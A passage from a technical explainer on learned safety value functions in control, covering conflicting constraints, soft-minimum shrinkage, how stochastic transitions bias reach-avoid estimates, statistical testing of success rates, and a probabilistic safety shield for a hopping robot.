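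**Each requirement can be met separately, but not all at once.** A conflict is likely if each safety policy protects its own margin while another margin turns negative. This can happen in a leaking corner when the engineer has taken the minimum of separately computed values. The test doesn't prove that no compromise exists, so the engineer should also solve for the joint value on a grid for a small version of the problem.

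**The safe set shrinks with every new constraint.** Some shrinkage is expected, since an extra requirement can never make a state safer. The rest can come from the soft minimum, which falls further below the exact minimum as margins with similar values are added. If a run from a rejected state keeps the exact minimum positive, the state was rejected unnecessarily, and raising κ or reducing the number of terms should recover part of the set. If the runs also fail under the exact minimum, the constraints may conflict, or the policy may need more training.

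### Failures that appear only under noise

Many learning methods assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state. The 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues lists seven methods as needing no model of the dynamics, and five of them do not consider noise.

With noise, the order of averaging and taking the minimum matters. Suppose the current margin is 1 and the next state has a value of 3 or −1 with equal probability:

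- Averaging first gives min{ 1, (3 − 1)/2 } = 1.
- Taking the minimum first gives ( min{1, 3} + min{1, −1} ) / 2 = 0.
- Assuming the worst outcome gives min{ 1, −1 } = −1.

Averaging first lets the good outcome cancel the bad one, so the state looks comfortably safe although half the runs fail. Taking the minimum first counts a good outcome as no higher than the current margin, so the result is never higher than the one from averaging first. It can still mislead, because if the bad outcome were −0.5 instead of −1, the result would be +0.25 and half the runs would still fail.

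Two algorithms that agree without noise can therefore learn different values with it. Rao and colleagues' safety equation averages over next states before taking the minimum. An algorithm that trains on one recorded next state at a time takes the minimum for each sample, and its squared loss then averages the results. In the example, the equation gives 1, but the sample minimums average to 0. Rao and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the samples match the equation on average, which a single recorded next state doesn't ensure.

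Testing for this fault takes many runs from the same state, because a single success is little evidence of a high success rate. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* used 4,000 runs per state to test whether the success rate was at least 99%, with a confidence level of 99.5%. A state with 3,980 successes passes, since the confidence interval starts just above 99%. With 3,970, the interval runs from about 98.8% to 99.5%, so the result is unclear. Fewer than 4.5% of the tested states were unclear.

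If noise causes the failures, the engineer can plan for the worst disturbance or learn the probability of success. Worst-case planning is right when the noise has a firm limit and failure is unacceptable, but it can reject almost every state. In the earlier one-variable system, which had to get below −1 while staying above −2, disturbances could be at most 0.5. If that limit rises to 4, the worst disturbance is too strong for the control to counteract, and no state outside the target is guaranteed to succeed. But if the disturbances are random and usually small, the system still reaches the target with high probability from many of those states.

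To learn a probability, the algorithm averages a yes-or-no outcome instead of a margin, as Ganai and colleagues do in RESPO. In the two-outcome example, this gives a failure probability of one half. The hopping-robot study used such a probability as a shield. Before each action, the program averaged the predicted chance of success over 100 simulated next states, and switched from a faster policy to a more careful one if the average was below 99%. At the noise level used in training, the robot completed an average of 97.2 of 100 runs with the shield and 90.8 without it. At a higher noise level, the figures were 91.0 and 83.1. Even with the shield, the success rate at the training noise level was below the 99% threshold. The researchers attribute this to the faster policy leading the robot into states unlike those in the training data.
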